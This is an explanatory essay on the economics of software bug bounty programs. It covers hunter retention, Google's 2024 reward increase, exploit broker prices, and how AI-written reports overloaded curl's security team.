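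| | Chance of getting that far | Total pay by then | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First find | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tenth find, one program | 1 in 71 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Hundredth find, one program | 1 in 5,012 | 631 | 0.13 |
| Tenth find, all programs | 1 in 11 | 17 | 1.55 |
| Hundredth find, all programs | 1 in 126 | 302 | 2.40 |

Suppose the first find pays $300, the median payment in Wachs's data. A hunter who makes a hundred finds in one program earns about $189,000, and the hundredth pays about $2,600, nearly nine times the first. But only one in 5,000 hunters who make a first find reaches a hundred in one program, so that chance is worth about $38 on average to a hunter starting out. A hundred finds spread over many programs pay less, about $91,000, but the chance of making them is worth $720 because far more hunters reach a hundred that way.

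Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hunter's time, so these figures leave it out. Including it would probably make staying in one program look worse, since later flaws should take longer to find.

An owner could try to keep hunters by paying more for later finds, though a hunter who has run out of ideas would still leave. To hold the expected payoff steady, total pay would have to rise as fast as the chance falls, so a hundred finds would cost about 5,000 times as much as the first instead of 631 times.

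### Most hunters leave, but a few stay

The table describes the prospects of a newcomer, which are very different from those of a hunter who has already made 99 finds. On the fitted curve, 28 percent of hunters who make one find go on to make a second, while 98 percent of those with 99 make a hundredth. If the fraction stayed at 28 percent at every step, as the simple model assumes, only about one hunter in 100,000 would reach a tenth find, compared with one in 71 on the curve. So the typical hunter leaves after a find or two, and a small group stays and keeps finding flaws.

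Wachs's larger dataset also suggests that some hunters stick with the same organisations. It covers 124,172 reports that 14,371 hunters made to 502 organisations between January 2014 and November 2021. For each hunter with at least two reports in a year, Wachs divided the number of reports by the number of organisations that received them. The average rose from between two and three in the early years to nearly four by 2020 and 2021. Wachs attributes the rise to hunters learning which organisations suit them and going back. The ratio would also rise if hunters found more flaws everywhere, so it is only moderate evidence of loyalty.

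Many hunters who leave a program go to a new one. In the 35 programs, the number of bugs found typically peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly as *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, hunters find 40 percent as many bugs in a program's tenth week as in its first, and 16 percent as many in its hundredth. Not every program followed this pattern, and the number found in Twitter's stayed almost constant.

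Maillart and colleagues tested whether launches draw hunters away from existing programs. For each new program launched in a month, existing ones received about 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month. The loss shrank as programs aged, and in one version of the analysis it disappeared after about 16 months, although the researchers had expected older programs to lose the most. Perhaps the hunters most likely to move had already left the older programs.

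Sridhar and Ng, however, found that new programs had no statistically significant effect on existing ones. They used HackerOne's private records, which they could access because Ng worked there. They objected that the earlier result could have cause and effect reversed, because organisations may join when existing programs are doing well. But that would make launches coincide with more reports, which would hide a loss and so can't explain why the earlier study found one.

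To deal with the problem, they used the number of recent data breaches in the news to predict how many organisations would join. They estimated that an existing program loses 0.07 reports a month for each new program, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true loss could be zero or about 0.2. At 0.2, an existing program would lose four reports in a month with twenty launches, which is as many as the median program receives. The result doesn't rule out the movement that Maillart and colleagues found. That movement may also be weaker in this sample, because all the programs in it started out private, with a more stable group of hunters.

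### Whether enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow

The software developer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a piece of software, any flaw will be obvious to someone. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws found in a bounty program rises as *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of hunters, so a program with twice as many hunters would be expected to have about 2.14 times as many flaws found.

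This supports the saying less than it seems. The data cover only rewards, so they leave out hunters who looked and found nothing, and they can't show how many flaws an extra searcher would find on average. Companies with more software probably also attract more hunters and have more flaws to find. The saying is also about all bugs, while the records contain only the ones somebody found. Chrome's flaw went unfound for 13 years, even though far more people look for bugs in Chrome than in most programs.

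The results do support the narrower claim that it helps to have many different people looking. If each hunter can find only a few flaws in a given system, an owner gets more from a new hunter than from more hours of the same one. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise programs to focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping successful ones. They criticise Uber for using its program to pick people to hire, which could discourage everyone who doesn't expect a job. But the few hunters who stay are so productive that an owner would be unwise to neglect them.

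HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview (Zorz, 2026, *What human hunters still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*) that adding AI models as bug hunters doesn't necessarily add variety, especially if they have similar training data and examine the same targets. Sprague expects routine finds to pay less and unusual ones to keep their value. HackerOne makes its money from its crowd of hunters, so Sprague has a commercial reason to argue this, but the argument fits the evidence on human hunters.

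### What a program costs, and what higher rewards bring

Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 HackerOne programs in late 2018 and early 2019. The average program paid out $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and received 156 valid reports a year, of which about 13 were critical. That is about $540 per valid report. They concluded that a program costs less than two software engineers, using a London figure of $65,133 each. The average is uncertain because a few programs paid far more than the rest, such as PayPal's at $3,766 a day. But even the top of their 95 percent confidence interval, about $122,000 a year, is less than the cost of two engineers.

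Sridhar and Ng point out that the figure leaves out platform fees and staff time. At the Pentagon pilot's ratio of valid to invalid reports, and an hour a report, triage would take about 1,300 hours a year. That is about two-thirds of an engineer's working year, or $34,000 in London wages. This would bring the total to about $118,000 before platform fees, so the saving over two engineers is small and may be zero. Walshe and Simpson also had no data on how many flaws an engineer would find.

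Walshe and Simpson also found that reports come in at a fairly constant rate after the first rush, which is compatible with the steady decline in the 35 programs. A rate that falls as *t*^(−0.4) drops quickly at first and then slowly, losing only 24 percent between a program's first anniversary and its second. A decline that slow is hard to see on a chart of cumulative reports. Walshe and Simpson relied on such charts, and for only six programs.

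Sridhar and Ng measured the effect of age on a larger scale, using more than 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, a big difference given that the median program received four. They estimate that a program receives about one fewer report a month for every eight months it runs. The effect was clear when they compared each program with its own past, but when they compared programs with one another, it was about a sixth as large and could have been chance. They had no data on which systems each program covered, and many programs add systems as they grow, so reports about an unchanging system may fall faster than Sridhar and Ng estimated.

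They also made the first academic estimate of price elasticity, the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program, so a 10 percent higher reward would bring only 1 or 2 percent more valid reports. If a program that pays the study's median bounty of about $367 for four reports a month doubled its reward, it would get about half a report more each month, and its monthly bill would rise from about $1,470 to $3,300. Each extra report would cost about $3,700, ten times the old price, because the program would also pay double for the reports it would have received anyway.

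Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters work largely for reasons other than money. This is good news for small organisations, as is their finding that a company's revenue and fame made almost no difference to how many reports it received. But elasticity could also be low because the easy flaws are gone, so that hunters who search harder for a higher reward still find few more. The estimate ignores severity, so it misses any benefit from more serious finds, and Sridhar and Ng think it is probably too low. HackerOne's program managers told them that beginners care least about the size of the reward and the best hunters care most. Google's large, sudden increase in rewards in 2024 is a cleaner test, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) uses it to estimate the effect.

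### What hunters say drives them away

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 56 hunters listed what mattered to them, another 159 rated the resulting 54 factors, and 24 gave interviews. The researchers used the ratings to give each factor a weight. The chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

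Scope had the highest weight in choosing a program, at 0.156, ahead of expected reward at 0.120, so a hunter comparing the two would put scope first about 57 percent of the time. Most of those interviewed preferred a wide scope because it gives them more places to look. A program's age had a weight of only 0.023. In the interviews, 11 hunters used age as a rough guide to how thoroughly others had already searched, and 12 preferred newer programs. Six preferred older ones, partly because the staff running them had more experience with reports. Age had a low weight because hunters want a good chance of finding something, and choosing a new program is only one way to get it.

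Hunters complained most about slow or missing replies, which 30 of the 56 listed without prompting and the raters also put first. Disappointing decisions came next, such as when staff downgrade a flaw's severity and pay less than the hunter expected. Unclear scope, poor support from the platform and duplicates ranked well below these. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a program's judgment of a report. Two said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument about scope.

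Hunters complain about slow replies even though Walshe and Simpson found that organisations met HackerOne's targets for responding and triaging in 97 percent of cases. Those targets cover only the first five to ten days. When Akgul and colleagues asked what a timely response meant, hunters most often mentioned the time to payment, and payment can come much later.

Hunters also have some reason to distrust how their reports are graded. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), which analysed 9,942 published reports in 316 programs, found that almost identical reports could get different outcomes and that hunters with better reputations did slightly better. Hunters can ask the platform to mediate, but eight of those interviewed had a poor opinion of mediation and five had a good one. Four thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them.

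Duplicates are the most obvious waste of hunters' work. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts them at 30 to 40 percent of submissions. Six interviewees blamed programs that are slow to fix flaws, since hunters can keep finding a flaw until it is fixed. The problem may be getting worse. HackerOne says that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, but that the number of valid reports still open rose 131 percent because new ones came in faster.

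The survey mostly reached people who were still hunting, so it could have missed complaints from people who had given up. That might make the problems look milder than they are.

### Telling a clean program from an abandoned one

When reports to an old program dry up, its owner may conclude that the software is now clean. The hunters may simply have left. The number of valid reports can't settle the question, because it depends on two things:

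valid reports = hours of searching × flaws found per hour

Suppose hunters spend 400 hours a month on a program and report one flaw every 100 hours, or four a month. If nine-tenths of them leave, reports fall to 0.4 a month. Reports fall just as much if everyone stays but flaws become ten times as hard to find. Users are safer only in the second case, since attackers don't stop looking for flaws just because hunters do.

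Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other industries. Hunters may be keeping flaws in banks to sell to criminals, or banks may have better security. Here too, the data fit both explanations.

A program's owner can estimate how much hunters are searching without relying on valid reports. Invalid and duplicate reports show that people are still looking, as does new activity on test accounts. If these hold steady while valid reports fall, the software has probably become harder to attack. Invalid reports are a less reliable sign now that AI has made them easy to write. Flaws that staff know about but haven't yet fixed are a better check. If nobody reports any of them for months, few hunters are searching seriously.

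The owner can also test whether hunters have left by changing the program and watching the response. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing hunters' attention to major updates and temporarily raising rewards to keep a program busy, and either change could also serve as a test. Inviting new hunters is probably a better test than raising rewards, since Sridhar and Ng found that higher rewards brought few extra reports. If thirty capable newcomers search for a month and find almost nothing, the owner has good reason to think the easy flaws are gone.

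Two separate groups can provide a rough number, by a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake:

estimated total flaws = (flaws found by group A × flaws found by group B) / flaws found by both

If one group finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If only two are in common, the estimated total is 150, and about 117 remain. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both groups will find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the owner should treat it as a minimum.

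## Google's 2024 increase in rewards: what higher prices bought

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010, after leaving its rewards almost unchanged since 2013. A bonus for an exceptionally good report could bring the top reward to $151,515. The program covers Google's online services, including YouTube and Blogger, and is separate from the one for Chrome. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, Google's engineers said they raised the rewards because the company's systems had become more secure, so flaws were taking much longer to find.

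The program sorts Google's services into tiers by how much harm an attacker could do there. Google raised rewards far more for the top tiers than for the bottom ones.

| Kind of flaw | Top tier, before | Top tier, after | Lowest tier, before | Lowest tier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run programs on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 | $1,337 to $5,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 |
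| Gives free access to files or a database | $13,337 | $75,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 |
| Lets an attacker run code in a user's browser or app | $7,500 | $20,000 | $100 | $200 |

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* uses this change to estimate the effect of higher rewards. Its six researchers all worked for Google, and one had co-written the announcement of the new rewards. They could study the company's internal records, but outsiders can't check those records, and Google had an interest in the result.

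### The rise in reports

The researchers counted the flaws that hunters reported to the program from January 2023 to December 2024, covering the 18 months before the increase and the six months after it. Excluding duplicates and anything found through grants or at special events, 487 hunters reported 957 flaws. For comparison, the researchers used two Google programs whose rewards had stayed the same, one for abuse of its products and one for its open-source software. In those two programs, 199 hunters reported 367 flaws. The researchers ended the study in 2024 because AI tools spread among hunters in 2025 and several other companies raised their own rewards.

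Hunters reported an average of 35.4 flaws a month before the rewards increased and 48.3 after, a rise of about 13 a month, or 37 percent. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur by chance only about seven times in 1,000. Reports to the two comparison programs rose 11 percent, which could easily be chance. If the main program had also grown by 11 percent without the new rewards, it would have reached about 39 flaws a month, so the higher rewards would account for about nine additional flaws a month instead of 13.

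Comparing averages can mislead if reports were already climbing before the change. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity test, which fits one line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them in July. The gap was again 13 flaws a month, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. The test had only six months of data after the change. It also looks for a sudden jump, but higher rewards would probably bring a gradual climb because flaws can take months to find. A second test, for a change in the line's slope, also found no statistically significant effect. Higher rewards may well have helped Google find more flaws overall, but the data do not establish it.

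The evidence on the most valuable flaws is much stronger. Hunters reported about six top-tier flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The regression test estimated the jump at two a month, and a jump that large would occur by chance only about five times in 1,000.

### Why the elasticities differ so much

The average payment in the main program rose 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of flaws rose 37 percent. The price elasticity for all flaws was therefore about 0.21 (37 divided by 177), close to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Sridhar and Ng estimated for HackerOne.

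The researchers also calculated separate elasticities for three overlapping kinds of valuable flaw. Top-tier flaws are those in the most sensitive services. Severity measures how bad the attack itself would be. Google's staff label exceptionally good reports "high merit". The study has two versions, and the table gives both elasticities where they differ.

| | Flaws a month, before | Flaws a month, after | Additional flaws a month | Elasticity |
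|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | 12.9 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 5.6 | 0.26 or 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.16 or 1.34 |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.0 | 7.24 |

The number of top-tier flaws rose 900 percent, from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, while the average payment for them rose 124 percent, from $7,417 to $16,626. The percentage increase in flaws was about 7.2 times the percentage increase in payment. The average payment was far below the $101,010 maximum because Google pays that much only for the worst attacks.

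Among the valuable kinds of flaws, high-severity ones had the lowest elasticity but the largest increase in number. Google received 5.6 more of them a month, compared with three more in the top tier. Elasticity measures change relative to the starting point. Hunters had been reporting about ten high-severity flaws a month, so 5.6 more was a 56 percent rise, while the average payment for them roughly tripled. Top-tier flaws had been so rare that three more a month was a tenfold increase.

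The elasticity is very uncertain because hunters reported only six top-tier flaws in the earlier period. The researchers give a range of 2.2 to 32.4. If hunters had happened to report nine such flaws, the elasticity would have been about 4.6, and if they had reported three, about 15.

The top-tier elasticity of 7.2 is also uncertain because the researchers divided by the change in what Google actually paid, which depends on what hunters happened to find. In the two comparison programs, the average payment rose 76 percent even though the posted rewards stayed the same. If we instead use the posted top reward, which rose 222 percent, the top-tier elasticity is about 4. That is still high enough to support the conclusion that hunters responded strongly at the top, but the exact figure is unreliable.

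Google's monthly bill for these reports rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The increase comes to about $11,500 for each of the 13 additional flaws, more than seven times the old average, partly because Google also paid more for flaws that hunters would have reported anyway. If Google valued only the three additional top-tier flaws, it paid nearly $50,000 for each.

The increase comes to about $1.8 million a year, enough to pay for 12 engineers at the $150,000 a year that Finifter and colleagues assumed for a browser developer in 2013, though a Google security engineer in 2024 surely cost more. Whether those engineers would have found the same flaws is a major open question, according to the researchers.

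### Professional and incidental hunters

The additional flaws could have come from existing hunters working harder or from new people joining. The researchers therefore separated veterans, who had sent Google a report before the increase, from newcomers, who sent their first one after it.

Veterans accounted for much of the rise in top-tier and high-merit flaws, even though they found fewer flaws in total. Some decline is normal, because hunters are always leaving. Newcomers found a larger share of all flaws than newcomers had in either of the two previous half-years, because a few of them were very productive. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, and most of them never found a real flaw, as in other periods.

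The researchers explain this by distinguishing two types of hunter. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using Google's products, or look for flaws as a hobby. Professional hunters earn a large part of their income from finding flaws.

By the hunter's formula, only professionals would respond to a higher price. Suppose an incidental hunter has already noticed a flaw and needs two hours to write it up, at $75 an hour. Any reward above $150 makes the report worthwhile, so raising it from $500 to $1,500 doesn't affect the hunter's decision. Now suppose a professional thinks that 200 hours of work, which cost $15,000 at the same rate, would give a 25 percent chance of finding a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on Google's servers. That chance was worth about $7,800 at the old reward of $31,337, so the professional would have looked elsewhere. At the new reward it is worth about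 $25,300, which is more than the work costs.

Most hunters are incidental, so their reports would hold down the elasticity for all flaws even if professionals respond strongly. That may also partly explain the low estimate from HackerOne. The researchers also think few easy flaws may have been left to find.

Microsoft had a similar experience. Katie Moussouris, who helped create its bounty program, said the program did not increase the number of reports but made them more focused on what the company wanted, according to Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*.

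### Other explanations for the rise

About 40 percent of the flaws in Google's main program had been in its cloud services. In October 2024 Google gave those services their own program with similar rewards. The researchers counted both programs together, but publicity for the new one could have attracted hunters even without higher pay. When they excluded every cloud flaw, leaving 500 flaws from 266 hunters, the total number of flaws no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier and high-merit flaws still did.

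That check could have missed a rise in the total, because in December 2024 Google gave a large grant to a small group of its best hunters, which drew them away from their usual work in the main program.

Google also changed how it graded flaws, which could explain part of the tenfold rise. The old top tier covered services through which an attacker could take over a Google account. The new one covers a set of domains and any flaw with global impact, so staff may have put some flaws in the top tier after July that they would have put lower before. The middle tier, which covers ordinary Google services, fell from about 29 percent of flaws to 14 percent, although its top reward had more than doubled. The researchers think hunters moved their effort to more valuable targets, but regrading would produce the same pattern. The rise in high-merit reports is harder to explain by regrading, because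 merit depends on the quality of the report and not on the tier.

The number of flaws available to find also changes as Google releases new code, though the researchers knew of no major change in 2024. They also knew of no major change in rewards at competing programs, but they could not check all of them. According to Google (2025), the company also offered new rewards for some Chrome flaws that year, which may have kept some professionals away from the main program.

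If the productive newcomers came from other companies' programs, part of Google's gain was a loss to those companies. The elasticity would then be smaller if every company raised its rewards at the same time. The researchers found that hardly anyone moved between Google's own programs, but they had no data on movement between companies.

### The increase in 2025

An appendix extends the counts to September 2025. Reports to the main program kept rising, but so did reports to the comparison programs, partly because Google had added AI products to one of them. Top-tier and high-merit flaws in the main program tapered off later in the year.

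One explanation is that higher rewards led hunters to clear a backlog of flaws that had built up while the pay was too low. In that case, the high elasticity applies only to the first six months, and Google would have to keep paying the higher price for fewer finds. Professionals may also have moved on when Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic offered new or larger rewards. The number of newcomers, including those who found a real flaw, did grow in 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was a delayed response to the money or a result of AI tools that made hunting easier.

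Google also reported record payouts across all its programs for 2025. According to the German news site heise online, the total was $17.1 million for 747 hunters, up from $11.8 million for 660 in 2024. The number of hunters paid rose 13 percent, and the average paid per hunter rose 28 percent, from about $17,900 to $22,900. Four invitation-only events accounted for at least $2.9 million of the 2025 total, so the rise doesn't show how well the standing offer was working.

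### What exploit buyers offer

Brokers offer much more than $101,010 for the best exploits (working attacks). In September 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an exploit that takes over an Android phone without any action by its owner and survives a restart, and up to $2 million for the same kind of attack on an iPhone. Google's bounties at the time went up to about $200,000, according to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019).

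Zerodium had just cut its price for an iPhone exploit by $500,000. Its chief executive said that sellers were offering many iPhone exploits, while Android was becoming harder to attack. A broker's prices are therefore a rough guide to how secure a product is.

Zerodium replaced its website in January 2025 with a page containing an encryption key. By then its competitors were offering more. Crowdfense had raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. SecurityWeek also reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for attacks on phones and said the end user was a non-NATO country.

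These are maximum offers, and outsiders rarely learn what a broker paid. Zerodium reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month in 2019, so it could have bought only about one exploit a month at its top prices. Google spent about $1.4 million a month on bounties in 2025, divided among hundreds of people. Brokers want a few rare exploits for widely used devices, while a bounty program has to pay for every kind of flaw in its scope.

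Apple has come closest to the brokers' prices. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. Bonuses, such as those for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, or for attacks that work on test versions of the software, can bring the total to more than $5 million. The maximum for an attack that needs one click from the victim rose from $250,000 to $1 million.

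Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, said the company was ready to pay "many millions of dollars" for the attacks that most closely resemble real ones, according to Ngo (2025), in *Apple announces $2M bug bounty for security exploits*. The only system-wide attacks on iPhones that Apple sees in use come from spyware companies, which spend millions of dollars developing each one. Apple also lowered its rewards for types of attack it seldom sees.

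Apple's new rates suit both professionals, who can earn large rewards, and newcomers. Apple now pays $1,000 for low-impact reports outside its bounty categories, because these are often a newcomer's first. It capped submissions in August 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Washenko's *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions* (2026).

### Why owners need not match the brokers

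A software's owner has to make the search worth a bug hunter's time, which can cost much less than outbidding a broker. Google and Apple both said they raised rewards because their products had become harder to attack, so finding flaws took longer. Neither said it was trying to match a broker's offer.

Many hunters would not sell a flaw to a broker at any price, or would do so only for far more than a bounty pays. Sellers have to stay silent while somebody uses the flaw, and they give up public credit. Selling can also be a crime. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, which had acquired eight exploits from an executive at an American defence contractor, according to SecurityWeek. The executive went to jail. Software owners can also attract hunters by paying faster. Apple has built markers into its operating systems that a hunter's attack can capture to prove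 how far it got. Apple can then check the claim automatically and approve the reward before it has fixed the flaw.

An owner can also defeat an exploit without buying all of it, because an attack on a modern phone usually combines several flaws and fails if the owner fixes any one of them. Google paid $605,000 in 2022 for an Android attack built from five flaws, as ForkLog reported, or about $121,000 per flaw. A broker's customer needs all five to work. This is a reason for owners to pay well for single flaws, but Apple pays proportionally less for separate parts than for a complete attack. Its security team wants to see how the parts fit together so that it can redesign the system to block similar attacks.

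Trying to outbid brokers might also fail. Moussouris argues that the buyers can always pay more, and Moussouris's *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder* listed higher broker prices among the likely results of million-dollar bounties. Governments buy exploits for purposes that can be worth far more to them than a fix is to the software's owner. A bounty also stops only the hunter who accepts it from selling to a broker. Rediscovery was rare in the browser data, so most flaws an owner buys are probably not ones an attacker already has.

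Moussouris had made a related argument in 2015, when she was chief policy officer at HackerOne. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes an economic model of the market for undisclosed flaws that the company built with researchers at MIT and Harvard. They concluded that price alone does not control the market, and that paying for better search tools would use up attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently than paying for flaws one at a time. Moussouris said in The Register (2015) that defenders should above all try to find the same flaws that attackers have found. The model is a simulation, and HackerOne had a commercial interest in the subject, but the AI searches at Mozilla and Google have since shown how much a better tool can find.

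These arguments are weakest for professionals who can build the few attacks that brokers want most. Google's increase suggests that professionals respond to money, but it can't show how many would turn down a broker, because the program covers websites and online services, while brokers mostly advertise for attacks on phones and browsers.

### Whether large bounties draw staff away

Very large rewards may also harm the companies that pay them. When Microsoft offered $250,000 for new kinds of hardware flaw, Moussouris warned that if hunting for flaws paid much better than other work, "there will be nobody left to fix them" (CyberScoop, *The bug bounty market has some flaws of its own*). Moussouris told Computer Weekly that hiring managers at such companies feared staff would resign, wait the six months until former employees could claim rewards, and then collect them.

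The concern is greatest for flaws in a product's basic design. Moussouris gave the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that researchers found in widely used processors. Such flaws are very hard to fix after millions of people have bought the product, so a chip company needs to employ the people who could spot them while it is still designing the chip.

Google's figures suggest that few employees would gain by leaving to hunt bugs. The average rewarded hunter received about $22,900 from Google in 2025, and Google paid about $330,000 in total for the 20 top-tier flaws in late 2024. Hunters can work for several programs, but their income is uncertain. Google and Mozilla had also hired some of their regular hunters. But Moussouris worries about the few people with rare skills, and averages are a poor guide to what they could earn. A single $2 million reward from Apple is more than ten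 years of a $150,000 salary.

Large rewards also create a motive for fraud. Moussouris pointed out in Nextgov's *Lawmakers probe bug bounty payouts* (2018) that an employee could put a flaw into the code on purpose, have a friend report it, and share the money. Few people would risk their job and prosecution for half of $5,000, but more might for half of $2 million. Companies keep records of who wrote each line of code, so they can check where a flaw came from before paying a large reward.

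## curl and Google's open-source program: when AI made reports cheap to write

By 2025 anyone could give an AI model source code and get back a document that looked like a security report, whether or not the code had a flaw. The best record of how this affected a bounty program comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and has blogged about its security reports for years.

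Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain curl or its library, libcurl. Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion in his May 2026 blog post *The pressure*. No company owns the project. In September 2025 its security team had seven maintainers, and several of them usually worked on each report, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

### What the bounty bought

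curl opened its program on HackerOne in April 2019, after earlier attempts to rely on other organisations' bounties had paid hunters unpredictably. Donations to the project covered the first rewards, almost $17,000 in all. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from companies, then took over the payments. That is probably why curl's HackerOne page showed only $16,300 in rewards when The Stack looked at it.

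By January 2026 curl's bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. That is about $1,150 per flaw, almost the same as Chrome's average in the early years of its program.

Most reports to curl's program had always been wrong. In January 2024 Stenberg counted 415 reports since the program began. Of these, 64 (15 percent) described vulnerabilities, 77 (19 percent) mostly described ordinary bugs, and the other 66 percent described neither.

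Telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug is often the hardest part of triage. In 2022 a hunter reported that a malicious server could keep curl in a pointless loop until it reached a time limit, which curl doesn't set by default. The hunter considered this a vulnerability, but Stenberg decided it was an ordinary bug because any server can already stall a transfer forever, so the flaw gave an attacker almost nothing new.

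### Bad reports that look good

Bad reports used to be easy to recognise. Then, in December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported that part of curl wrote past the end of a memory buffer. The report was in good English, with plenty of detail and a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the problem, then asked the user where it was. After several more rounds of questions, he closed the report that afternoon. The flaw did not exist, and the user's replies looked AI-generated.

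In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his name for AI-written reports that describe no real flaw. Reports he couldn't attribute to AI had also got worse. Only about 5 percent of all reports described real vulnerabilities. In one week that December, the team confirmed none of the 12 reports sent through HackerOne, though good ones were still arriving, some by email (Stenberg's weekly email of December 20, 2025). A report the following week was 736 lines long.

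Stenberg wondered whether hunters had already found the easy flaws in the program's first five years. His counts suggest that this was a small part of the problem. The program confirmed 64 vulnerabilities by January 2024, about 13 a year, and 23 more in the next two years, about 11 a year. The share of reports confirmed fell mainly because the team received many more reports.

### Reading reports costs more than writing them

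A team reads about 7 reports for each real flaw when 15 percent of reports are confirmed, and 20 when 5 percent are.

Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes, and sometimes for one to three hours. If 3.5 people spend an hour each, a report takes 3.5 hours. That is within Stenberg's range, but the true average could be less than half as much or three times as much. Triage then takes about 23 hours for each real flaw at a confirmed rate of 15 percent, and 70 hours at 5 percent. At $75 an hour, the wage used earlier for a browser engineer, those hours cost $1,750 and $5,250. Triage probably cost more than the average reward of $1,150 even in the good years, and more than four times as much in 2025.

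The curl project didn't pay for most of the time its maintainers spent on reports, but that time was limited. Stenberg could lose three hours to a bad report and still get other work done. Some of his colleagues may have had only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

The hunter's formula explains why the bad reports kept coming. A report with a 1 percent chance of earning $1,150 is worth $11.50 on average. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour gains by sending it if the work takes less than 23 minutes. Before AI, producing a plausible report about a C program took far longer. The formula leaves out the 3.5 hours that curl's team spends reading the report.

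Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a more extreme example from the security vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan. The vendor has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but the arithmetic is right if every finding gets a half-hour review.

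### After the rewards stopped

curl stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. Its new policy, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Stenberg also moved the project's reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site where curl's developers share their code, partly to make the change obvious.

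curl took vulnerability reports through GitHub for a month. GitHub emailed the full text of each report, which risked leaking secrets. It also gave the team no way to discuss a report without the reporter or to publish the invalid ones. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Reports had fallen sharply in February, but Stenberg couldn't tell how much of the fall came from ending the rewards and how much from the move to GitHub. In the two weeks after the return, no reporter questioned the lack of a reward.

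Then reports came back in greater numbers than ever. By April, they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 percent, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost every report involved AI. Over the first ten months of 2026, about 43 percent of reports described ordinary bugs. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, more than half described something that needed fixing, compared with a third before 2024.

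The table applies the same assumption of 3.5 hours a report to both periods.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Confirmed rate | 5% | 15% |
| Reports read per real flaw | 20 | 7 |
| Triage hours per real flaw | 70 | 23 |
| Triage hours a week | 12 | 25 |
| Real flaws a week | 0.2 | 1 |

The team confirmed three times as many real flaws per hour of triage, but had to spend twice as many hours on it. The actual increase in hours was probably larger, because Stenberg says that better reports take longer to assess. The team also had about six times as many real flaws to deal with, and for each one somebody has to write a patch, work out which versions it affects and publish an advisory.

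### A year of overload

By May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In July the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month, a pause it announced as the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with paid support contracts still got help. Stenberg thought some worried companies might buy one, but none did. The maintainers went back to reviewing features and fixing documentation, and they plan to repeat the pause. Stenberg said in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

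The overload returned in the autumn. On September 15 an Anthropic researcher reported the most serious flaw in curl in three years. In principle, a malicious server could use the flaw to run code on a computer uploading a file to it, though Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to October 14. That release fixed 24 vulnerabilities.

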